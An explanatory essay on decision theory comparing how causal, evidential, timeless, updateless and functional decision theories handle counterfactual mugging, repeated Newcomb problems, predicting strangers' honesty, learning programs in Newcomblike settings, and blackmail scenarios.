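A TDT agent's graph for Nesov's game has a logical node for the output of her computation on the input "the coin landed tails and the predictor wants $100". Arrows run from this node to what she does when he asks and to his prediction. The coin has a separate node, with no arrow to it from her computation. Her act affects her wealth only if the coin lands tails, and his prediction affects it only if the coin lands heads.

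She first updates on what he has told her, which raises the probability of tails from 0.5 to 1. She then sets the logical node to "pay" and recalculates everything downstream. She hands over the money, and he would have predicted that she would. The coin is not downstream, so it stays at tails, and her payoff is −$100. When she sets the node to "refuse", his prediction changes too, but after tails it doesn't affect her payoff, which is $0. She therefore refuses.

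The agent understands the link between her choice and his forecast, and she knows that someone with her policy would have missed out on $10,000 after heads. But she gives heads a probability of zero, so this possible loss does not affect her calculation.

The rule about recalculating observed facts gets the hitchhiker to pay, but it does not help in the counterfactual mugging. It covers only facts that depend on the agent's output, as the rescue did. Here, her output affects neither how the coin landed nor whether she is asked for money, because the predictor asks everybody after tails, including people he expects to refuse.

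A TDT agent can still take account of people who do not exist. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin and has her play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the version of herself who would have seen the other side. He has worked out that version's move. If both versions run the same computation, her output determines the other's move and therefore her actual payoff, so she cooperates. In the mugging, by contrast, what would have happened after heads does not affect what she actually receives.

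Yudkowsky saw this problem when he announced TDT. He thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent who expected many such games would rewrite herself to pay. But he admitted, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'". He wanted the agent to decide as if she did not know how the coin had landed, and then to act on that decision even though she did know. He could explain this informally but not turn it into an algorithm.

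Readers disagreed about whether TDT could be extended so that the agent pays. *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010) collects several of their answers. One reader called TDT "underspecified" and reported Nesov's view that a person can set it up by hand to pay, which others doubted. Another found it odd that a theory called timeless would value the same policy at $4,950 before the toss and −$100 after it. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that TDT's answer "seems undefined". That is true of TDT as a project, since Yudkowsky never completed it, but the parts he had published lead to a refusal. For the agent to pay under those parts, someone has to add the unrealised outcome of the toss to the graph as something she cares about, or stop her from updating.

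An updating agent might also pay if she suspects she is a simulation. Suppose that after heads the predictor makes his forecast by running a copy of her and telling it that the coin landed tails. When she hears the request, she could be the real woman after tails or the copy after heads. If she thinks these are equally likely and cares about the real woman's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950, so even a CDT agent pays. Neal's argument for taking one box from a nearly perfect predictor works the same way.

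This reasoning makes her answer depend on the predictor's methods, and it can lead her into bad bets. Suppose he asks for $101 after tails, gives only $100 after heads, and runs two copies of her to make his forecast. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the real woman or either copy, she values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33, even though the policy of paying loses 50 cents on average.

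### Dai's updateless method

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* models the agent in the problem as a program that has to choose an output. The program has source code S and an input X, which contains all its memories and observations. It treats the world as a larger program that runs S, and compares how the world would run if S returned different outputs on X.

If the agent does not know which world it is in, it considers a list of candidates P₁, P₂ and so on. For each possible output Y, it uses what Dai calls its "mathematical intuition" to estimate how they would all run. It then returns the Y with the highest value of

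Σ P<sub>Y</sub>(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

where E₁ is a complete history of how P₁ runs. P<sub>Y</sub> is the probability of those histories if S returns Y on input X, and U is the utility of the whole collection of histories. The formula contains no step in which the agent rules out candidates because of what it has seen.

Dai writes the counterfactual mugging as a short program that starts the agent with $100. If the coin lands on the losing side, the program runs S on that input and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands on the winning side, the program runs the predictor, which predicts what S would return on the losing side, and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". Each side has a weight of 0.5. With a perfect predictor, giving is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 and keeping is worth $100, so the agent gives. The difference is $4,950, the same as before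 the toss, even though the agent's input now includes the fact that it has lost.

Dai argues that an agent who never updates can still learn, using the example of an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the colour that comes out. If the first ball is red, an updating agent would then say 4/9, and so does Dai's. Its input is "red", and S is never called with that input in the runs where the first ball was white, so its output for "red" doesn't affect those runs. The agent can therefore ignore them and choose the best answer for the runs where the first ball was red.

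A UDT agent behaves like an updating agent unless something in a possibility excluded by its observation depends on the output it is choosing now. There is no such dependence in the ball example, because nobody checks after a white ball what the agent would have said after a red one. There is in the counterfactual mugging, because the predictor's response to the winning toss depends on what the agent would have done after the losing toss.

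*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) suggests treating the predictor's forecast as a second place where the agent chooses, without knowing which place she is in. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) similarly describes the agent as all her copies at once, with her decision affecting both outcomes of the coin toss.

### Policies in Functional Decision Theory

Dai's 2009 version of UDT chooses an output for the input the agent has received, while the later version chooses a complete policy. The two versions agree in the mugging because the agent's only decision is what to do after tails. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote to their paper on FDT that they also prefer a version that chooses policies. They set it aside for simplicity because, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

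They do not discuss the counterfactual mugging, but their formula gives an answer. As in the hitchhiker's case, an FDT agent treats what she observes as an input to her function, so after tails she sets the function's output for the input "tails" and leaves the coin's probability unchanged. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950. An FDT agent who chose a policy would get the same result.

This works only if she uses the probabilities she had before she learned how the coin landed. If she has already updated them, tails has probability 1 in the formula, and she refuses to pay, as a TDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say which earlier time her probabilities should come from, so the formula alone does not determine whether she pays.

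### Reasons to pay

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks the reader to imagine that the coin lands heads, and the predictor says he would have given her $10,000 if she had been someone who would pay. She would then wish she were that sort of person. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so she should want to be someone who would pay, and that requires her to pay when he asks. CDT's defenders reject the last step, as they do when the player sees two full boxes.

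Another commenter gives a more familiar version of the problem. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel that they owe it to him, since he made a good bet on their behalf. However, they also have a friendship to protect and may want Bob to do the same again, and neither reason applies to paying the predictor. Bob might also have handed over the winnings whether or not they would have repaid him.

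*Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of the problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, presents a card game as equivalent to the mugging. Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. She wants him to think it is low. Suppose she loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is the probability Bob assigns to the card being high.

If Alice never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 each time and she loses 25 cents. When her card is low, she could show it and lose nothing. But if that is her policy, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she has one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for hiding them. An agent who updates on her low card shows it, while a UDT agent keeps it hidden. Bob needs only an accurate idea of how Alice plays to make this inference.

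A person who wrote a program to play such games would also write one that pays. Someone thinking today about how to make decisions is in much the same position, at least for games that have not begun. The argument is weaker when the coin has already landed, just as a CDT agent sees no point in changing her program for a predictor who has already copied it.

In a symmetrical version of the game, the predictor asks the player for $100 however the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay on both sides always end up $9,900 richer, and people who would refuse on both always get nothing. Caring about the side that didn't come up is therefore profitable every time, not just on average. But a TDT agent may pay in this version even if she doesn't care about that side. If she sees that she would reason identically after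 heads and after tails, she can treat both answers as one output. Paying then costs her $100 and brings her $10,000 in the world she is in, whereas paying in Nesov's original game brings her nothing in that world.

An agent could also pay because it cares what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that preferences about unrealised outcomes can be coherent. They can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which a person's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. The proof evaluates the outcomes of every available decision, including those nobody took, so it covers unchosen treatments and policies but not coins that might have landed differently. It also doesn't require anyone to have such preferences.

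### Reasons to refuse

Suppose the agent wants money only in the actual world. She can agree that if the coin had landed heads, she would have missed out on $10,000, and that she would have signed a contract to pay if anyone had offered her one. But the coin did not land heads, and nobody offered her a contract. Repeating that the policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss gives her no new reason to pay, because she never denied it.

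Nesov ends his post by asking whether giving up the $100 counts as "winning". He is alluding to Yudkowsky's argument for one-boxing, that a rational agent should do whatever gets her the money rather than cling to a particular way of reasoning. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Nesov points out that this argument could equally favour refusing to pay. Someone who acts as if she had bound herself to take one box in Newcomb's problem usually finds a million dollars in it, whereas doing the same in the mugging only leaves her $100 poorer.

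Paying is probably easier to accept because the predictor asks for only $100. One commenter changes the example so that the predictor asks for fifteen murders, and would have provided some enormous benefit if the coin had landed heads. Others reply that anyone who hears such an offer should conclude that she has gone mad. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't address the case in which she knows the offer is genuine. If the benefit is large enough, the calculation that favours paying $100 also favours the murders.

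Another commenter invents a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would *refuse* Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. The usual answer is that the agent has just met Omega and has no sign of No-mega. But she is supposed to choose the policy that looked best before she observed anything, so it is not obvious that she may use this fact.

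### Judging from which earlier state?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) examines where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. For someone who hears about the game in advance, it comes from her uncertainty about a coin that nobody has tossed. The agent in Nesov's story never has that uncertainty, because she learns about the coin and how it landed in the same conversation. To calculate an expected gain of $4,950, she has to adopt the viewpoint of someone who knew the rules but not the result. If she adopts the viewpoint she had before she knew that Omega existed, she also has to consider No-mega and every other predictor she might have met.

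*Embedded Agency* describes UDT as an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but one that makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, which real agents can't do. Most people have never considered what they would do if they met Omega, let alone estimated how likely they are to meet him, so they have no earlier plan to follow.

One proposal is to judge requests from the moment when the agent adopted an updateless theory or was built. Her maker would want her to pay unless he already knew that the coin had landed tails. On this view, which requests she should accept depends partly on history. She may refuse a few that were settled before she existed and accept the rest, much as a learner makes some early mistakes. This is a reasonable account of how an updateless agent could arise, but it gives little guidance to a person who faces the request today and has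 not yet decided what sort of agent to be.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The choice of starting point becomes harder if the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. If the digit is odd, he asks for $100, and if it is even, he gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid. An agent who cannot calculate the digit gives each result a probability of 0.5, so the policy of paying still seems to be worth $4,950. But if the digit is odd, an even digit was never possible in the way that heads was, although the agent did not know this.

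Dai's 2009 method still leaves some updating in this case. His agent never rules out a candidate world because of an observation, but its mathematical intuition improves as it thinks. Once it works out that the digit is odd, it knows that the part of the program with the $10,000 never runs, so it refuses to pay. A predictor who foresees this will not pay the agent when the digit is even. Before calculating the digit, the agent therefore expects to lose $4,950 by learning it, and would do better not to calculate it.

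Yudkowsky sketched a combination of UDT and TDT that avoids this result. The agent would still take into account worlds she knows to be impossible, such as one in which the third decimal digit of pi is 3 rather than 1, so she would pay no matter how much she had calculated. But she would need to decide how much mathematics to treat as unknown, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between the first digit of pi and the millionth. Paying when the offer depends on the millionth digit seems no stranger than paying when it depends on a coin, but hardly anybody would pay because pi might have begun with a 4. Anyone who knows enough arithmetic to understand the offer already knows that pi begins with a 3.

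### Dai's later doubts

Dai no longer sees UDT as a clear advance. In 2023 he listed the main problems he had tried to solve, or had hoped others would, and judged most of them wide open. He recalled that UDT had at first seemed to deal with several puzzles at once, including Newcomb's problem, the counterfactual mugging and how to reason when one has copies. Nobody knew then that the remaining problems would stay open for so long. One of them is how people could use the theory at all, since they can't read their own source code as Dai's agent does when it tries to prove what depends on its output.

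Dai also had doubts about how UDT handles *indexical* values, which are preferences about oneself, here and now. The woman who keeps her $100 because she wants money in the world she actually lives in has such a value. UDT's utility function ranks complete histories of all the candidate worlds, so it cannot express a preference about whichever one she turns out to be in. Dai concluded that UDT "solves" this problem only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values.

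Dai also pointed out that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. Before the toss, the woman would gladly change herself into someone who pays, and after tails she would gladly change back. A reply to Dai compares her with an impatient person whose present and future selves disagree about when to enjoy a reward. On this view, a rational person should be able to settle such conflicts by a kind of bargaining among her selves. Such a bargain is easy to reach before the toss, when she could still end up on either side of it, but after tails she has to pay the $100 and has nothing left to gain from the bargain.

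## Repeated encounters, reputation and being read by others

The woman in the counterfactual mugging will never meet the predictor again, but most real dealings affect later ones. Other people may remember what an agent did and treat her accordingly (reputation), or forecast what she will do before she has done anything (prediction). If agents who do well survive or multiply while others disappear, agents' choices also affect who is left to meet (selection).

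CDT has no difficulty with reputation or selection, because their effects come after the act. It disagrees with TDT about prediction, where the forecast comes before the act. Reputation and prediction are hard to tell apart in daily life. People trust a woman who has kept her promises for years, and they may also trust a stranger whose manner suggests that she will keep hers. Yudkowsky separates reputation from prediction with a repeated version of Newcomb's problem.

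### Newcomb's problem with later rounds

Suppose the predictor plays many rounds with the same agent and bases each forecast on what she did before. A CDT agent may then take only the opaque box in the first round. She gives up $1,000 because this makes the predictor more likely to fill the box next time, not because she thinks it puts a million dollars in the box in front of her. The sacrifice is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a full box in the next round by more than 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000.

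A CDT agent can treat honesty in the same way, keeping a promise today so that people will trust her tomorrow. CDT can also handle a version of Parfit's Hitchhiker in which the driver looks up the traveller's reputation online. The conclusion that a CDT traveller keeps her money depends on assuming that her reputation won't matter to her later, and Yudkowsky himself asks whether that is realistic.

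He then changes the predictor to one that is right 90 per cent of the time about people who take one box and about people who take both, whatever they did in earlier rounds. If an agent takes one box for five rounds and both in the sixth, there is a 90 per cent chance that the opaque box is empty in the sixth, the same as if she had taken both boxes every time. The predictor is therefore not relying on her reputation, and a CDT agent who knows this has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind in any round. A TDT agent takes one box every time, as she would in a single game.

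People form habits, which complicates the example. If taking one box today makes someone more likely to take one box next week, and the predictor can detect the habit, then today's choice influences next week's forecast, and CDT can account for that. Habit would not help an ideal CDT agent, because she works out each choice afresh.

### Counting back from the last round

If the CDT agent and the predictor both know which round is last, she cannot gain by building a reputation. Suppose there are five rounds. In the fifth, she has no later rounds to consider, so she will take both boxes. The predictor can work this out too, so he will leave the opaque box empty in that round whatever she has done before. Taking one box in the fourth round therefore gains her nothing in the fifth, so she will take both boxes in the fourth as well, and he will foresee that too. The same reasoning, called backward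 induction, applies to the third, second and first rounds, so she gets $1,000 a round.

Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how many rounds there will be doesn't help her if everyone knows an upper limit, however large. She would take both boxes in the last possible round and therefore, reasoning backward, in every earlier round too. This reasoning lacks a starting point only if every round might be followed by another.

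The argument also requires a predictor who anticipates her thinking. The table shows what each agent can expect over five rounds from three predictors. The predictor who copies her previous choice fills the box in the first round, and afterwards only if she took one box in the round before.

| How the predictor decides | CDT agent | TDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies her previous choice | $5,001,000 | $5,001,000 |
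| Is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever she did before | $505,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Foresees every choice | $5,000 | $5,000,000 |

Against a predictor who copies the agent's previous choice, TDT and CDT agents both take one box four times and then take both boxes in the fifth round, because nobody is forecasting that choice. A TDT agent isn't committed to one-boxing in general and will exploit a naive predictor as readily as a CDT agent. Yudkowsky concludes that CDT gives the right answer only when other people's treatment of an agent depends strictly on what she has already done.

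Real people do not usually reason all the way back from the last round. *The possibility of co-operation*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes a 1986 experiment by Selten and Stoecker. Their subjects played 25 ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma in a row. Typically both players cooperated for some rounds, then one defected, and neither cooperated for the rest of the game. Had they used backward induction, they would have defected from the first round. A CDT agent who expects such partners has good reason to cooperate early, so she will do better among ordinary people than the five-round argument suggests.

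### How well people read strangers

A driver who has never heard of the traveller can't rely on her reputation, so he has to judge her on the spot. Yudkowsky cites Paul Ekman's work on facial expressions as evidence that people can do this. That evidence is weak, because *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, a 2020 review, finds no scientific support for Ekman's idea that tiny facial movements give liars away. It also reports that decades of research have not produced any reliable non-verbal sign of lying.

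People still judge whether someone is lying slightly more accurately than they would by guessing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would usually have scored 50. They correctly identified 61 per cent of true statements and 47 per cent of lies.

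Experts seem to be no better than other people at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006) analysed 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later looked at individual scores and found that the best, about 75 per cent, were no higher than the best scores expected from guessing alone.

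The driver, though, wants to know what the traveller will do. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran a closer test of this in 1993 with 99 participants. Strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. They then predicted one another's choices more accurately than chance.

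In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the experiment three times with variations and reanalysed data from a 2002 replication by Jeannette Brosig. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means that players can't tell cooperators from defectors.

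| Study | Players | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, in groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, in groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
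| Pooled, with two other experiments | | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

The other two experiments in the pooled figure are the 1993 study and a 2012 replication by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt. The effect did not appear in Study 1, possibly because it used the largest groups. The effect was largest in Study 3, but the players knew that their partners would learn what they had chosen, so reputation may have mattered to them. Without Study 3, the pooled ratio falls to 1.99. Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them.

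The ability disappears in some settings. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The students predicted 109 of 206 choices correctly, against about 108 expected by chance. They seem to have judged others by themselves, since 87 per cent of their predictions matched what they had just chosen to do to the same person. Parfit's Hitchhiker is more like the games announced before the conversation, because the driver asks about the payment and watches the hitchhiker answer.

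### Would the driver read her well enough?

When a life is at stake, paying can be the better policy even if the driver tells sincere promises from false ones with 54 per cent accuracy. Suppose he believes 61 per cent of sincere promises and 53 per cent of false ones, as in Bond and DePaulo's averages, and rescues the travellers he believes. If the payment is $1,000 and death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, a traveller who would pay expects 0.61 × (−$1,000) + 0.39 × (−$1,000,000) = −$390,610. One who would refuse expects 0.47 × (−$1,000,000) = −$470,000.

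A weak impression of a traveller's honesty may not change what a selfish driver does. In Yudkowsky's $100 version, he should rescue her whenever he thinks the chance of payment is above 20 per cent. Suppose he starts out thinking that half of all travellers pay. If this one seems honest, he should raise his estimate to about 54 per cent, and if she seems dishonest, lower it to about 45 per cent. Both estimates are above 20 per cent, so he should rescue her whether or not she is willing to pay.

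His impression affects his decision only if his starting estimate is between about 18 and 23 per cent. The pooled result from the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is a little better, and corresponds to judging both cooperators and defectors correctly about 60 per cent of the time. That widens the range to between 14 and 27 per cent. Outside that range, a driver who reasons carefully rescues everybody or nobody, unless a particular traveller makes an unusually strong impression.

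Because her life is at stake, the traveller should probably still be someone who pays. Suppose she sees only a 1 in 500 chance that the driver's estimate is in the range where his impression matters. If being sincere then makes him 8 percentage points more likely to rescue her, sincerity is worth 0.002 × 0.08 × $1,000,000 = $160, more than the $100 she might have to pay. For everyday favours, the gain can be too small to justify paying. If a lift is worth $200 to her, raising her chance of getting it by 8 percentage points is worth only $16, even if the driver always acts on his impression.

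A TDT agent also has to consider what makes the driver's predictions accurate. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, asked 422 people around the world to predict how 94 students had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some saw a silent video of two or three seconds, some a photograph, some only the player's gender, and some nothing at all. Those who saw a face did no better than those told only the gender. A forecast based on gender, like MacAskill's forecast based on nationality, gives a TDT agent no reason to pay. Half an hour of conversation may reveal more about an agent's intentions than a short silent clip, but the experiments do not show how much of the predictors' accuracy comes from intentions.

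In the same study, predictions improved in every group once people learned how the players had acted in the first round. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, a review by Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser (2022), similarly reports that people are fairly good at interpreting past behaviour and the situation, but often misjudge what personal characteristics such as attractiveness reveal about how cooperative someone is.

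Knowing a speaker's incentives can be far more useful for detecting lies than watching how she behaves. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, had 32 students describe a school course they had liked or disliked. Half would have to spend another 15 minutes watching a clock if they told the truth, and the other half if they lied. All 32 followed the incentive. In a later experiment, judges decided whether speakers were lying. Those who saw only the speakers' behaviour were right 58 per cent of the time, while those who saw only the instructions describing the incentive were right 97 per cent of the time.

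A driver who noticed that every selfish traveller gains by keeping her money once she reaches town would leave them all behind, including a TDT agent, unless he knew how that agent made decisions. Her willingness to pay helps her only if he can detect it, and her desperation may make that harder. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are strongly motivated to be believed.

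### Learning from results

An agent who plays many rounds could repeat whatever has worked best, without any theory of what depends on her choice. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied computer programs that learn this way when their surroundings respond to their policy as well as to their acts. In one of their examples, the makers of a self-driving car test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers cannot tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks best. But once they know that the car is always careful, they may start cutting in front of it.

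The programs keep an estimate of the reward from each act, update it after each try, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. A program's policy is the probability with which it takes each act. Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every act it uses is at least as good as any other available act, given how the surroundings respond to that policy. They prove that a program that keeps trying every act, and whose estimates become accurate, can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If another act had a higher reward, the program's estimates would eventually reflect this and its policy would change.

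In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 points when full and the visible box always holds 5. The predictor knows the probability *p* that the program will take one box and fills the opaque box with that probability. One-boxing therefore earns 10*p* points on average, and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5.

| *p* | One box earns | Both boxes earn | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
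| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Whatever its current policy, the program finds that taking both boxes earns 5 points more than taking one, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often. If the program settles on a policy, it will be two-boxing, which earns 5 points a round, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

The outcome would be different if the predictor forecast each act with fixed accuracy and the program could not randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem. If the predictor were reasonably accurate, one-boxing would earn more on average, so the program would learn to take one box. Trial and error can therefore lead to either answer, depending on whether the predictor forecasts each act or only the overall policy.

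In some problems of this kind, the best policy is also ratifiable, and a program may learn it. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the man will be. The best policy is to pick a city at random with equal probability, which makes both equally dangerous. A program that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate cannot settle on this policy. Bell and colleagues had more success with programs that choose more randomly when their estimates are close. When the rewards were changed so that the best policy was to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, these programs reliably learned it, provided their randomness was reduced slowly enough.

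A program can also keep one-boxing if it stops experimenting, because it then never learns that taking both boxes would score higher. Or it could estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts, so that it compares an average of 10 points with an average of 5 and takes one box. Bell and colleagues say this approach avoids the problem in principle, but they leave open how practical it would be.

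## Blackmail and the policy of refusing

A blackmailer would like to know in advance who will pay. If he can forecast this, he may never threaten a person who would refuse, even if she has no reputation and will never meet another blackmailer. A CDT agent sees a point in refusing only if other blackmailers will hear of it. A TDT agent may refuse even if nobody will hear of it, as long as the blackmailer chose whom to threaten by forecasting how they would respond.

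### A program that only payment can stop

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the *mechanical blackmail* problem, in which a blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once he starts the program, he cannot stop it. He predicts the agent's choice perfectly and starts the program only if he expects her to pay.

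| | Agent | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| He does not start the program | $0 | $0 |
| He starts it and she pays | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| He starts it and she refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

CDT and EDT agents both pay, because once the program is running they can only lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing. The blackmailer foresees this, so he threatens them. Both agents would have paid for a chance to commit to refusing before he made his forecast.

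An FDT agent considers what follows from each output her function could give when its input is the blackmailer's demand. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", he foresees that and leaves her alone, so she refuses. A TDT agent also refuses if she recalculates the demand as she recalculated her rescue in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

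Suppose the blackmailer always threatens payers and mistakenly threatens refusers with probability 0.0009. Refusers then lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 that payers lose. An FDT agent would therefore refuse even after receiving a threat, knowing that it was a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the probability of a mistake were 0.0011, refusers would lose $1,100 on average, and she would pay.

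Refusing is the better policy whenever the harm times a refuser's chance of being threatened is less than the demand times a payer's chance. Here the harm is a thousand times the demand, so refusing is better only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a thousandth as often as payers. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, the target is a computer program that trades shares. The blackmailer demands $100 million and threatens a loss of $150 million, so refusing is better even if he threatens refusers almost two-thirds as often as payers.

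The blackmailer gains $1,000 if his target pays and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, so he should start the program only if he is more than about 99.9 per cent sure that she will pay. People detect lies poorly, so he could hardly become that confident by studying a stranger's face. He may not need to read her face if practically everyone in her position pays. But if more than about one target in a thousand would refuse, and he cannot tell which ones, he loses money on average by threatening anybody.

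### The termite letter

In the *XOR blackmail* problem, refusing to pay changes who receives a letter but does not prevent any harm. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he asked. He sends her a letter asking for the money only if she has termites or would pay, but not both (an "exclusive or", or XOR). The letter explains this rule.

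| | The house has termites | The house has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. A payer's expected loss is $1,000,000*t* + $1,000(1 − *t*), and a refuser's is $1,000,000*t*, so refusing saves $1,000(1 − *t*) on average. If *t* is 0.1, payers lose an average of $100,900 and refusers $100,000. Ten per cent of each group have termites, but the letter reaches 90 per cent of the payers and 10 per cent of the refusers.

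An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given that she has the letter and pays, she cannot have termites, so she loses only $1,000. Given that she has it and refuses, she must have them, so she loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-knowledge does not help her here, unlike in the chewing-gum case. Even if she knows she is going to pay, she still finds paying better, unless she gives refusing a probability of exactly zero. Anyone who can predict her can therefore get her to pay for good news about events he did not cause.

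The earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein shows how expensive paying can be. Their share-trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. If the program's policy is to refuse, it loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average. If its policy is to pay, it loses another 0.996 × $100 million on average, for a total of $100.2 million.

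CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay for the termite letter, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has received the letter, and therefore has termites. The CDT agent says if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still had termites, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent says she would have had termites but no letter.

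A TDT agent reaches the same answer as an FDT agent if her graph is right. In that graph, the letter must depend on both her output and the termites, and the termites must not depend on her output. When she sets her output to "pay", she recalculates whether the letter arrives but leaves the probability of termites unchanged. Drescher's case with the digit of pi has the same structure. An agent would pay if she tried to choose whether she had termites, as the agent in Drescher's case tries to choose the digit.

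### Telling threats from offers

A TDT agent needs a policy that refuses blackmailers but still pays the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, who also says something like "pay me, or else". In the 2009 discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argued that an agent should not respond to most threats, because responding gives other people a reason to make them. She should respond only to offers that she wants people to have a reason to make. If an opponent will destroy the universe unless she pays a ransom, she should refuse and die with him, even if he has resolved to ignore her decision. If he offers to trade silver for gold at a rate that benefits them both, she should accept.

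One way to apply the distinction is to ask what the other party would lose by carrying out his warning. A commenter on Samin (2024), *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. The bank would rather have the house than nothing, so repossession is in its interest once she stops paying, and she should not treat its warning as a threat to resist. The driver also loses nothing by leaving a traveller who won't pay him. The mechanical blackmailer, however, loses $1,000,000 by publishing, and he would not have started the program except to get his victim's money.

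Samin agrees, provided that nobody has deliberately become, or created, a person who wants to carry out the threat. For example, a gang might hire a man who enjoys breaking windows. He loses nothing by breaking them, but the gang chose him so that shopkeepers would pay.

Reputation makes the test harder to apply. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that mafia members may gain respect by carrying out their threats, although it expects that doing so would hurt a threatener's reputation in most cases. A gangster who burns down one shop may earn more from the others than the fire costs him. His interests at that moment put him in the same position as the bank. Commenters on Samin's post disagree about criminal punishment for a similar reason. Samin thinks that punishment that exists only to deter would not work on sufficiently intelligent agents, while one commenter answers that the state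 has an interest in punishing anyway, to discourage others.

It is more useful to ask what would happen if people like the agent never gave in. The gangster would have no reason to visit the shops, so their owners would be better off, but the driver would have no reason to stop for travellers, who would die. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in to extortion encourages others to extort, whereas successful bargaining gives nobody a reason to cause harm.

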